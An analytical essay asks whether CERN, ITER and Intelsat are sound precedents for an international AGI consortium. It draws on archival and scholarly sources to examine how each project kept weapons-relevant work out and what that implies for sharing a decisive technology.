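*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) contains an early statement of the idea that these projects differ from the Manhattan Project in their stakes. Levin and Maas wanted to know when AGI research would reach a "runway", a stage at which the main theoretical problems are solved and a government could finish the work with a huge engineering effort. They were not criticising any proposal for a consortium. To estimate how much a government might spend, they turned to history.

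At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build, and they expected ITER to average just under $2 billion a year during construction. Even the International Space Station cost only $11–15 billion a year. They note that several countries shared the cost of these scientific projects, none of which had "similar geopolitical urgency" to the bomb or the moon landing. They also find the space station's lower cost unsurprising, given its lower strategic importance. They infer that governments which understood AGI would spend on it as they had spent on the bomb. The survivorship objection adds an inference that Levin and Maas do not make, that these governments would be unwilling to share AGI.

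Spending is only a rough measure of stakes, however. The comparison uses the peak year for two American programmes but the average year for the others, which makes the gap look wider than it was. Apollo cost as large a share of GDP as the atomic bomb, yet it gave the United States prestige but no means of coercing anyone. Cost also depends heavily on the engineering, so a decisive weapon might be cheap.

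Levin and Maas use the F-35 to show how much governments will pay for a strategic advantage. They put its cost to the United States at around $16 billion a year over 60 years, more than the space station. But the United States developed the F-35 with allies, so high military spending does not rule out sharing. How governments treated a technology, such as whether they kept the research secret or which countries they excluded, is probably a better guide to its stakes than what they paid for it.

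Their argument about timing is more troubling for the precedents. They thought governments found it easy to support cooperation on AI in 2020 because AGI seemed remote and working alone offered little short-term gain. That would last only as long as governments believed that no amount of money could get them to AGI quickly. Once the remaining work looked like engineering, they would decide that enough money could. Each government would then reason that its rivals could get there quickly too, and would rush to be first, even if none of them wanted AGI to dominate the others.

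If they are right, states might set up an AI consortium while the stakes seem low and then have to hold it together after the stakes have risen sharply. CERN's members have never faced that test, because no discovery there has offered one of them a chance to dominate the others. So even if an AI project today closely resembled CERN in 1954, we still wouldn't know what would happen to it later.

In 2020 Levin and Maas believed that the flip had not yet happened, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. That premise no longer holds, since the hardware for the leading AI cluster alone already cost billions of dollars in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Levin and Maas had suggested that a sudden jump in a laboratory's funding would signal that it had found productive ways to use the money, so by their own test the field is much closer to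 the runway than it was. They also assumed that private companies could not afford the final sprint, which now looks doubtful. If companies can pay for it, governments may not be the ones deciding when it starts.

It is less clear whether governments' incentives have reversed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. But this was only a recommendation, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. This is not enough evidence to establish how states now see the military value of AI.

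### Choosing cases more carefully

Some writers on AI have chosen their precedents in ways that avoid part of the problem. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already citing them as models for AI and because they differ in important ways. He also points out where governance failed. The variety of cases widens the range of stakes considerably, but choosing cases that are already popular brings in whatever biases made them popular.

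*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from five higher-stakes international security agreements, including the one behind the IAEA, and covers breaches such as the Iranian nuclear programme that came to light in 2002. This largely fixes the restricted range, but the cases are still selected on the outcome because states reached all five agreements. They are therefore much more informative about how such agreements hold up than about how often states manage to reach one.

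Anyone who adds failures to the list has to decide which ones to include. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) recommends counting a case as a failure only if success was possible. For instance, no governments pooled their AI research in 1930, but there were no computers then, so their inaction is not evidence that governments are unwilling to cooperate.

The principle is sensible but hard to apply here, because people disagree about whether agreement was possible. A critic would count the Baruch Plan as a failed attempt to share a decisive technology. An advocate might answer that the approaching Cold War had doomed any large agreement between Washington and Moscow, whatever the technology, so the case should be left out. That may be right about 1946, but an advocate who excuses every failure this way will again end up with a list of successes.

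### What one success can prove

The advocate can correctly reply that a single success refutes a claim that something is impossible, no matter how the advocate found it or how many other attempts failed. For example, CERN is a counterexample to the claim that states never share control of an expensive technology.

But a success refutes a claim of impossibility only for cases that resemble it in the respects that matter. Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept", which is fair if the concept is that a country that leads in a commercially and strategically valuable technology may choose to bring in its allies, as the United States did. A sceptic might instead claim that no government would share a technology that could let another country coerce it. Intelsat does not refute that claim unless communications satellites posed that risk.

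Hatz argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear technology can be useful even when the two differ a great deal, and that we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. She is right about comparisons that serve as warnings or supply concepts, but a comparison meant to prove that something is possible requires a close match.

Even a perfect match would show only that agreement is possible, and a government deciding whether to begin years of negotiations will want to know how likely agreement is. The survivorship objection doesn't show that either. It removes one reason to think that states would share a decisive technology, but gives no reason to think that they would refuse. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent before hearing of CERN should still put it at about 10 percent afterwards. Whether 10 percent was a sensible starting estimate depends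 on what happened when governments tried to reach such agreements.

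## Was weapons-relevant work kept out of CERN and ITER?

Weapons-relevant work was largely kept out of both projects. CERN's founders built accelerators and left out the nuclear reactor that some of them wanted, and ITER pursues the branch of fusion research with the weaker connection to bombs. But neither field looked harmless at the start. In the late 1940s most officials still associated nuclear physics with the bomb, and American, British and Soviet scientists began their work on fusion in secret. Each field therefore allows a comparison between the work that states shared and the work they kept to themselves, often with the same governments involved in both.

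### The reactor that CERN's founders left out

According to *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004), high-energy physics was not yet a separate field from nuclear research when physicists began to discuss a European laboratory. People associated physics with power reactors, weapons and state secrets. Governments restricted the movement of physicists and technical information between the United States and Western Europe, and even among European countries.

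In occupied Germany, the Allies treated accelerators themselves as sensitive. A law of April 1946 banned research in eight areas they considered militarily significant, including applied nuclear physics and the construction of reactors. German physicists could not restart their only cyclotron, a small accelerator from the wartime fission programme, until 1947. In August 1948 the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen order a betatron, another type of accelerator. Its energy would have been 30 million electronvolts, about a thousandth of what CERN's first large machine later reached.

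Less than two years after that refusal, Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate at Columbia University, proposed that West Germany help to run a major accelerator laboratory. He made the proposal at a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950, with the State Department's approval. His resolution called for regional research centres where countries would pool money to buy instruments that none could afford alone. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island that nine American universities ran together. Brookhaven was assembling a large accelerator and about to start up a research reactor, so many Europeans assumed that Rabi wanted both for Europe.

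Rabi was firmly against a reactor. Krige reports that he repeatedly said it would ruin the collaboration. Reactors were tied to atomic power, and each government would put its own programme and special relationship with Washington ahead of a joint laboratory. In a published exchange of letters, *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005), Krige added that the French were actively promoting a reactor and that it "would necessarily exclude Germany". The choice of machine therefore affected which countries could join.

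This is good evidence for the survivorship objection. Brookhaven had shown that an accelerator and a reactor could share a site, and CERN's most influential American supporter thought that European states would share only the accelerator. However, this was a prediction that CERN's founders never tested. It may also have been true for only a few years, because in 1957 France, West Germany and four other countries signed the treaty that created Euratom, an organisation for civilian nuclear energy.

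Schopper (2005), a former director-general of CERN, thought that Krige's article gave Rabi too much credit. European physicists such as Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger had already proposed a joint centre, and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont had brought politicians together behind a similar idea. Krige replied that he had wanted to explain American aims, not to settle who deserved the credit. Schopper did not dispute the account of the reactor. If he is right about the earlier proposals, American influence may have affected what the laboratory contained more than whether it was created.

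The founders then wrote the restriction into the treaty. Under Article II of CERN's Convention, "the Organization shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. The article also limits the organisation to accelerator laboratories and related cooperation. The military clause was already in the original treaty text, which is in the British foreign ministry's records (FCDO, 1960). Article III asks members to help with the exchange of scientific information, but any member can withhold information if it believes that sharing it would harm its security.

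The Soviet bloc did something similar in 1956, when eleven socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes the institute's commitment that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". Dubna had been a secret site under military control. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025) describes how the ministry responsible for Soviet atomic weapons proposed the institute and how the Communist Party's leadership gave it formerly classified facilities. Soviet leaders had evidently decided that they could safely share equipment they had previously hidden.

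### Military reasons for a civilian laboratory

Some of CERN's supporters had military motives, even though weapons work was kept out of the laboratory. President Truman had announced his support for the hydrogen bomb a few months before the Florence meeting, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. Krige explains that this made it useful for Europeans to continue unclassified research that Americans could draw on. Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, pointed out in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft had all grown out of foreign discoveries that Americans had access to.

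American officials also wanted to know what other countries' scientists could do. A State Department panel that included Rabi noted in 1950 that scientific exchanges let Americans discreetly assess their Soviet and other colleagues. Krige infers that CERN could serve as a base for informal intelligence gathering, though he concedes this may sound too conspiratorial. Gordin (2007), reviewing Krige's *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, adds that neutral Geneva was chosen deliberately, and that part of the purpose was to make European science apolitical and liberal but also Western-leaning.

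Rabi said at CERN's thirtieth anniversary in 1984, in a speech that Schopper quotes, that the atomic bomb "had a large part in making CERN possible". Military value was one reason for the United States to support the laboratory, so the agreement to create CERN can't be explained by governments seeing no military value in physics.

But the United States supported CERN without becoming a member, and did not have to share its weapons research. It had been much less generous about atomic energy. In 1947 Belgian politicians wanted help with nuclear research in return for uranium from the Congo, and Secretary of State George Marshall at first replied that American law forbade him to exchange such information. American diplomats also looked for ways to undermine Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the communist head of France's atomic programme, who had proposed a partnership with Belgium. Hof and colleagues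 found this in the diplomatic correspondence.

The political situation, as well as the technology, was different in 1950 from 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly and, in Krige's view, made the United States more willing to share information with its allies. That willingness still had limits, and Rabi's proposal gave German physicists access to a large accelerator but not to a reactor.

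CERN did not bring rivals together at first, either. Soviet delegates informally asked about joining in 1955, but CERN, which had suspended new admissions for at least two years, turned them down. It began to exchange staff with Dubna in 1960 and later agreed to supply equipment for a larger Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov. The shipments needed export licences because Western governments restricted sales of sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc. Hof and colleagues report that the European governments approved the parts from their countries, but the United States blocked a laser and similar equipment, and the staff at Serpukhov had to find replacements.

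All this makes CERN slightly better evidence than it would be if everyone had always regarded accelerators as harmless. If CERN's chance of success in a world where rivals can't share decisive technology were 65 percent, rather than the 75 percent in the earlier invented example, its success would raise the estimated probability that they can share it from 10 percent to about 12 percent. A much larger increase would be hard to justify, since the founders had left out the most sensitive machine and the members were mostly friendly countries.

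### Magnetic and inertial fusion

Scientists are trying to get energy from fusion in two main ways. ITER will use magnetic confinement, which holds the hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. Inertial confinement uses powerful beams, usually from lasers, to compress and heat a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that fusion happens before the pellet blows apart. This produces a miniature thermonuclear explosion, and weapons scientists can use such experiments to study how warheads work.

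Magnetic fusion research also began in secret. Governments assumed that any nuclear research must have important military consequences, according to *Science Mega-Project Communities* (Robinson, 2019), a doctoral thesis on CERN, ITER and the International Space Station. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov broke this secrecy in 1956 by lecturing on controlled fusion at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Britain declassified magnetic fusion in 1957 and the United States followed in 1958. That year scientists presented 105 papers at a United Nations conference in Geneva, and found that their separate national programmes had taken almost identical paths.

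Magnetic fusion has a real but remote connection with weapons. Robinson's explanation, that scientists soon realised it had no military applications but took longer to persuade everyone else, is therefore a little too simple. Fusion reactions release neutrons, which can turn some materials into fuel for ordinary nuclear reactors, and some of that fuel can also be used in bombs. According to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Starpower* (1987), the Soviet programme's long-term goal was a hybrid reactor that would use fusion in this way. The connection is remote because a state that wants plutonium can get it much more easily from an ordinary reactor.

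Inertial fusion has stayed much closer to weapons research than magnetic fusion has. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), which advised the US Department of Energy, recommended that scientists pursuing inertial fusion for energy take "maximum advantage" of the research "conducted for defense". Civilian work on inertial fusion still depended on a military programme more than 30 years after the United States had declassified magnetic fusion research. The leading American laser-fusion machine, the National Ignition Facility, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons. No group of states has built an inertial-fusion counterpart to ITER.

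The comparison fits the objection well, since states created a worldwide consortium for the civilian branch but not for the one that weapons scientists needed. But it is only one comparison, and the two branches also differed in how ready they were for a joint machine. Soviet scientists achieved very good results with a tokamak in 1968, and researchers elsewhere adopted the design after a British team confirmed those results. ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* explains that by the mid-1980s the field was close to needing a much larger machine. Inertial fusion had no equally obvious next step, so it might have remained national even without its military uses.

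### The Pentagon's objections to ITER

The security dispute continued after declassification. Before the 1985 Geneva summit, the Soviet Union proposed the project that became ITER. Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, recalled in ITER's *Evgeny Velikhov* that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his deputy Richard Perle were "totally against the initiative". An American official remembered shouting matches over it in the White House Situation Room. Velikhov counted the State Department among his supporters, but several people whom Robinson interviewed said that it had opposed the project on security grounds.

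The arguments were about particular technologies as well as the Soviet Union in general. The Office of Technology Assessment listed powerful particle beams, microwave generators and instruments for measuring hot plasma among the equipment that could be modified for military use. Perle accused Soviet agents of exploiting Western scientific openness to gather militarily useful information. Opponents also feared that Soviet scientists would gain valuable know-how from years of working with Western colleagues, which would be much harder to control than equipment shipments.

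Supporters of the project accepted that the risk existed but thought opponents exaggerated it. Magnetic fusion research was already public, and the United States had also learned from the Soviet Union, including how to build a gyrotron, a type of microwave generator. Adapting fusion equipment for weapons was also difficult. The United States was spending billions of dollars to turn such technologies into parts of its planned missile defences, even though its own scientists had helped develop them. If a component was still too sensitive, the partners could restrict access to it, redesign the machine or ask the Soviets to supply the component.

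American intelligence officials seem to have sided with the supporters. William Martin, who was executive secretary of the National Security Council, later found a memo in which Robert Gates, then the second-ranking official at the CIA, wrote that although the evaluation had been hurried, "we can find no good reason not to go forward". Robinson quotes the memo from a letter Martin wrote in 2012. The memo is some of the most direct evidence of how a government judged the military stakes before agreeing to one of these consortia. It supports the objection, because the project went ahead after officials had decided the stakes were low.

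The United States also limited its commitment at first, proposing in 1987 that the partners design ITER together without deciding whether to build it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this avoided the problem of technology transfer, because the partners would not be developing the technology jointly. The office also expected the United States to stay out of any major joint construction with the Soviet Union until it had resolved the security dispute, which would probably require a presidential decision. The joint design work ran from April 1988 to December 1990, according to the US Department of Energy.

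No president had to make that decision during the Cold War. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the members did not sign the agreement to build ITER until 2006. This weakens ITER as evidence of cooperation between military rivals. The superpowers' agreement on a joint design during the Cold War was a considerable achievement, but they never tested whether the Pentagon would let American engineers build the machine with Soviet ones.

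By 2006 governments seem to have worried much less about the military risks. India had joined the negotiations the year before, although it had nuclear weapons and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Robinson takes this as a sign of how clearly non-military the project was. Still, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of fusion technology were among the legal subjects that the negotiators took 11 international conferences to settle.

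The dispute also matters for using CERN's design as a model, because its rules would offer little help to a joint project with secrets to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment considered CERN as a model for running ITER and admired its technical record, but noted that it had no system for protecting sensitive technology. The Office also considered having each partner develop its part of the machine separately to limit the exchange of information, but expected this to be unacceptable because the partners wanted to share techniques and results.

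### ITER's record so far

ITER has succeeded only in that its members agreed to build it and have kept going. Even if it stays on its current schedule, research will start nearly half a century after the Geneva summit.

ITER's membership has also been unstable. Robinson recounts that the United States left in 1998 after disagreements about the cost of the engineering design, and returned in 2003. Canada withdrew after no other member backed its proposed site. Japan and the European Union then fought hard over where to build the machine, until Europe won Japan's consent with a package of joint research projects and an informal understanding that the first director-general would be Japanese. Under the final agreement, a member cannot withdraw for the first ten years, and one that leaves after that must still pay its share of the construction costs.

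None of this trouble was clearly related to weapons. Most of it came from money, prestige and industrial contracts. A project with high military stakes would probably face the same disputes, along with security fears. ITER does show that countries with poor relations can remain in a consortium for a long time, which is useful evidence that such a project is feasible. But it gives little reason to expect a joint project to produce results quickly.

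Russia's case shows that low military stakes do not guarantee cooperation. Hof and colleagues date Russia's exclusion from collaborations with CERN to 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. Russia remains a full member of ITER. The research has low military value in both places, so that can't easily explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Russia was never a member of CERN, while it is a party to the ITER agreement and supplies parts of the machine. If so, a treaty and a practical need for each other's components may protect a consortium better than the low military value of its research.

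### Physics projects that failed

Particle physicists have long hoped to build an accelerator shared by the whole world. CERN, Dubna, Serpukhov and the American laboratory Fermilab developed lasting exchanges during the Cold War, but Hof and colleagues note that plans for a joint global machine came to nothing. The hope outlived the Cold War but is not much closer to being fulfilled. Crease (2026) reports in *The future of particle physics* that Chris Llewellyn Smith, a former director-general of CERN, told a meeting in November 2025 that the hope seemed to be "receding over the horizon" as world politics became more polarised.

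The United States planned the Superconducting Super Collider, an enormous accelerator, in the 1980s and cancelled it in 1993. The historian Michael Riordan, whose talk Crease describes, considers the American determination to "go it alone" and outcompete Europe a major cause of the failure. The collider began as a national project, though the United States could have looked for partners from the beginning, so it is more a failure to form a consortium than the collapse of one. The United States also abandoned a national accelerator called ISABELLE, and the Soviet Union abandoned one called UNK, but those cancellations are weak evidence about whether states will share.

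ITER also had an unsuccessful predecessor, an international tokamak called INTOR that the Soviet Union proposed in 1978. Scientists from several countries studied the idea together, but according to Robinson, the high cost and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 kept governments from committing to it. According to ITER's own history, the cause was a lack of political determination. The partners merged INTOR into ITER in 1987. The two proposals involved much the same technology and had similarly low military stakes, but US-Soviet relations had changed most.

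These failures show that rivals may be unable to agree on a joint machine even when it has little military value, so military stakes don't explain every failure. Cost and bad diplomatic relations were enough to stop INTOR.

The Super Collider should worry advocates of a joint AI project more than the other cases do. If Riordan is right, the United States was unwilling to share the lead in particle physics, where it stood to gain prestige and discoveries but no power over its rivals. It would probably be even less willing to share a technology that it thought could give it such power.

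### Filtering and separation

States may have agreed to share accelerators and magnetic fusion because the parts with the most military value had already been removed or had never been there. CERN and ITER would then be evidence only about cooperation on research with less military value. Rabi's opposition to a reactor, the CIA's assessment of fusion and the continued military role of inertial fusion all support this reading.

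A more favourable reading is that the negotiators skilfully separated out a part that governments could share from fields they considered dangerous. On this view, negotiators dealing with other sensitive technologies should look for a similar part, even if the field as a whole has military uses.

The facts fit both readings. Neither reading supports the claim that states would share a decisive technology itself, because in both fields they shared something else. The favourable reading does support a more modest claim, that a consortium can form even in a field connected with weapons.

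CERN is better evidence than ITER that weapons-relevant work was deliberately kept out. In 1950 the planners of the European laboratory had a real choice about whether to include a reactor, and the French wanted one. With magnetic fusion, the decisive step was scientists' realisation that it offered no practical route to a weapon, which is not something negotiators can arrange.

The separation was also unusually easy to make. Reactors are large and serve a different purpose from accelerators, so visitors to Geneva could see that CERN did not have one. CERN's members could publish their results because nobody could learn from them how to build a bomb. Separation would be much harder where the same equipment and knowledge served both civilian research and weapons work, and whether AI can be divided in this way is a separate question.

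Keeping weapons work out of CERN did not restrain that work in its member states. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, the year before it signed CERN's Convention, and went on to develop a hydrogen bomb as a member. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. Neither country had to choose between CERN and a nuclear arsenal, which is partly why CERN was easy to join. Someone who wants an AI consortium mainly to advance research might be happy with a similar arrangement, but it would do little to stop an arms race.

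## How strategically important were communications satellites when Intelsat was founded?

The American government thought communications satellites were very important in the Cold War, so Intelsat is a harder case for the survivorship objection than CERN or ITER. CERN's founders left out the machine that worried governments most, and ITER went ahead after officials judged its military risks small. But most of what the United States hoped to gain from satellites depended on persuading other countries to use them.

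### Why the United States wanted a global system

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Eight days later President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme "in which we could win". Grosselin's history of early American policy on communications satellites describes the competing advice Johnson received. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun wanted to aim for the moon and give everything else lower priority. Congressman Overton Brooks wanted to put communications, weather and navigation satellites to work immediately. Soviet rockets could lift much more, but the United States was ahead in the small electronics that made a satellite useful. Kennedy took both pieces of advice in his speech to Congress on 25 May. He proposed the moon landing and also asked for $50 million to speed up communications satellites, a goal he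 described in one sentence.

The second motive was influence in developing countries. Many of them had no reliable long-distance lines, or depended on lines that Western European powers still controlled. A satellite system could reduce that dependence and carry American radio and television. Senator Albert Gore Sr. thought it would help win over the "one-third uncommitted part of the world". Kennedy's policy statement of July 1961 therefore promised global coverage, even where service would lose money.

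The telephone company AT&T threatened this plan. It had a near monopoly on American long-distance calls, and in the summer of 1960 it told the federal regulator it intended to build a global satellite system. Forethought explains that AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so ground stations need expensive equipment to track them. The alternative was a geosynchronous satellite, which circles the Earth once a day and stays above the same region, so ground stations can be much simpler. Most of the profitable traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries. Congress created COMSAT in 1962 partly to keep AT&T from controlling the system.

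The United States also had military reasons to want satellites, which could reach troops in remote places and might keep working after a nuclear attack that destroyed radio networks. Forethought adds that the armed forces wanted geosynchronous satellites because the ground stations could be portable, and that they influenced the choice of that design for Intelsat. But in a letter printed with the State Department's 1964 *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, Congressman Chet Holifield told President Johnson that the Pentagon's own plan was for medium-altitude satellites and that a geosynchronous system would not meet military specifications. Grosselin credits the choice to developing countries, which wanted cheap ground stations. Military needs therefore probably affected Intelsat's design less than Forethought suggests.

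### The voting bargain

American and European officials met in Rome in February 1964 to explore terms. The State Department's paper for the delegation listed eight objectives, including a single global commercial system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership". The department wrote that American bargaining power might peak in the system's early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the communications technology. It also predicted that the Europeans would let COMSAT manage the system at first if they got assurances about what would follow.

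In August 1964, governments signed an agreement on interim terms, and governments or their telecommunications bodies signed a second one, the Special Agreement, on money and contracts. Both appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its number of votes and its share of the costs, which were initially estimated at $200 million in total. According to Forethought, the negotiators based the quotas on expected telephone traffic, including long domestic calls such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure.

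The Special Agreement gives the United States a quota of 61.0 percent. Forethought puts it at 60.1 percent, but the national quotas add up to 100 only with the higher figure. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 percent between them, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 percent (61.0 × 0.83).

| Share of votes (percent) | At the start | With newcomers at their limit |
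|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States had enough votes to win any ordinary decision alone, but it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required members with another 8.5 votes to attend. On 14 listed subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget and the admission terms for new members, a decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of those, so at least one European government had to agree. Britain, France or West Germany alone could make up the difference. The other members had 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything the United States opposed.

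The Europeans could delay some decisions but not block them permanently. If members failed to agree within 60 days on the satellites for the first global system, or on the budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases, the number of votes the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 at the start. Once new members joined and diluted those three countries' quotas, the United States would have needed at least one more supporter. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

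The Europeans accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The interim agreement called for a conference on permanent arrangements, which the governments hoped to bring into force by 1970. The permanent agreements, which took effect only in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent regardless of how much the United States used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. The United States had expected to lose influence, and was willing to give up some control later if it had control early, when the members would choose the type of satellite.

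A government could also leave Intelsat's interim arrangement on three months' notice, after settling its bills, while ITER's members could not withdraw for ten years. Easy exit presumably made governments less wary of joining Intelsat, but states would probably be less willing to allow easy exit if a departing member could take a dangerous technology with it.

### The military system that stayed separate

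The Pentagon tried to share the commercial system so that the armed forces would not have to build their own satellites. From October 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explored having COMSAT provide satellite circuits for the government's emergency communications network. American officials took the idea to London, Paris, Bonn and Rome in March 1964. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports a British official as saying that the European governments had discussed the plan briefly and considered it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to take part in a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military.

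The plan also had opponents in Washington. Holifield pointed out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had exposed serious weaknesses in government communications. He thought it unwise to make the most sensitive military traffic depend on a company that had to pay dividends and satisfy foreign partners. James O'Connell, the president's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the United States would look hypocritical if it promoted a peaceful global system while its armed forces used nearly half of each satellite.

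The Pentagon eventually had its own satellite system. NORAD (1968), the North American air defence command, counted 24 working satellites, and the armed forces had bought 36 ground terminals to use with them.

This episode is better evidence for the survivorship objection than anything in CERN's history. CERN's founders never tested Rabi's prediction about a reactor, but at least two governments reportedly said they would stay out of Intelsat's system if the military was involved. Intelsat may therefore have been possible only because its members excluded the most sensitive use.

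The separation was not complete, because under a 1967 policy the American government was to use commercial circuits wherever they were good enough and keep its separate satellites for needs only they could meet. The government also encouraged selected allies to use its military system, at their own expense, instead of building rival ones. It was therefore willing to share the use of its military communications satellites, but not control over them. Grosselin notes that satellites for detecting missile launches or photographing foreign territory were too sensitive to share at all.

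### Rockets and the policy on foreign satellites

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with some changes, carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Special Agreement dealt with this by leaving rockets out of what members shared. Members did not split the cost of developing rockets, apart from adapting them for Intelsat's satellites. They could freely use inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts, except those concerning rockets and launches, so they could buy a launch without learning how to build a rocket.

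American export policy went further. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965) gave government departments a new policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. Forethought describes it as a ban on launching any communications satellite from the United States outside Intelsat. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) was more flexible. It allowed officials to refuse help if the technology was critical to building a communications satellite system and the other country intended a use that was inconsistent with the single global system or, for a military satellite, with the American defence system. Officials judged each request separately and did not have to accept the applicant's stated purpose.

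The restrictions covered satellites, rockets, their components, detailed drawings, manufacturing methods and launches, but not ground stations. The White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966) told departments to encourage less-developed countries to build ground stations. A country with a ground station became an Intelsat customer, while one with its own satellites might become a competitor.

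The United States withheld rocket technology partly because of missiles, but it withheld civilian satellite technology largely to protect Intelsat's monopoly, so not every American restriction is a sign of military danger. Arms-export rules did cause Intelsat some trouble, and Forethought reports that Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

### Symphonie

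France and West Germany soon tested this policy. Both belonged to Intelsat, but in June 1967 they agreed to build two communications satellites together, called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) traces the decision to a wish to catch up with American aerospace companies, win more of Intelsat's contracts and give Europe, especially France, more political weight. The two governments first called the project purely experimental and argued that this made it eligible for American help. Within a few months they unofficially admitted that they saw it as the first phase of a working system.

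In the spring of 1970 France and West Germany failed to obtain several important types of equipment for the project from American manufacturers. By the end of that year the project's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973.

The French-German Symphonie satellites eventually flew on American rockets. The United States, France and West Germany settled the terms in diplomatic notes of 21 and 24 June 1974 (listed as the State Department's *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*), and the first launch followed that year. Historians usually say that France and West Germany had to promise to use the satellites for experiments, not commercial service. Such a condition would fit American policy, which allowed officials to refuse a launch that would undermine the single global system.

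The CIA's account of the dispute is mostly about money. American officials feared that a subsidised regional system would take traffic away from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs. They had also worried about radio interference, until experience showed that operators could probably avoid it. The CIA listed no military purpose among the reasons for Symphonie. This suggests that by 1970 American intelligence regarded an ally's communications satellite as more of a commercial and political problem than a military one.

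### ELDO, the consortium that failed

Symphonie's builders had planned to launch it on Europa II, a rocket developed by the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). European governments and Australia set up ELDO in the early 1960s, after Britain offered to turn its Blue Streak missile into the first stage of a civilian launcher. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Neither Europa II nor its predecessor, Europa I, ever put a payload into orbit. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes how European work on satellites continued after ELDO had failed.

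A list of successes leaves out cases like ELDO. It was founded in the same years as Intelsat and had several of the same members, but nobody proposes an "ELDO for AI". At first sight it also supports the objection, since ELDO developed rockets, which were much closer to weapons than satellites were, and it collapsed while Intelsat flourished.

ELDO's resemblance to a missile programme does not explain its failure very well. European governments agreed to form ELDO even though its main component came directly from a missile programme, so it counts as a success on the question of whether states can agree. It failed later because of technical trouble, rising costs and British doubts that the rocket would ever compete with American ones. European countries then built another launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. If the resemblance to missiles had caused ELDO to fail, Ariane should have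 failed too.

The United States was also more willing to help with rockets than the Intelsat agreements suggest. *U.S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow 1966) describes an American offer of training, use of NASA's test facilities and some technology from Atlas, a launcher originally built as an intercontinental missile. In return, ELDO's members would have to promise not to use this help for communications satellites outside Intelsat or to improve anyone's nuclear missiles. They would also need American permission to share it with other countries. Some officials hoped that a joint civilian rocket would absorb money and engineers that France might otherwise devote to its nuclear force. A technology's closeness to weapons can therefore give a leading country a reason to support a consortium, at least among allies and with conditions.

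ELDO is more useful as a warning about design. Each of the main countries built its own stage, and the parts never worked together reliably enough. Symphonie had a similar problem, because France and West Germany insisted on splitting the contracts equally and had to rearrange the work several times to keep the balance. Intelsat's agreement required its managers to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among members only when competing bids were comparable. This probably helped Intelsat move quickly, but it favoured American companies. According to the CIA, firms outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

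### Important, but not decisive

Communications satellites were far from militarily decisive. They could improve command over distant forces, carry propaganda and win prestige, but the United States could not have coerced the Soviet Union by threatening to withhold telephone circuits.

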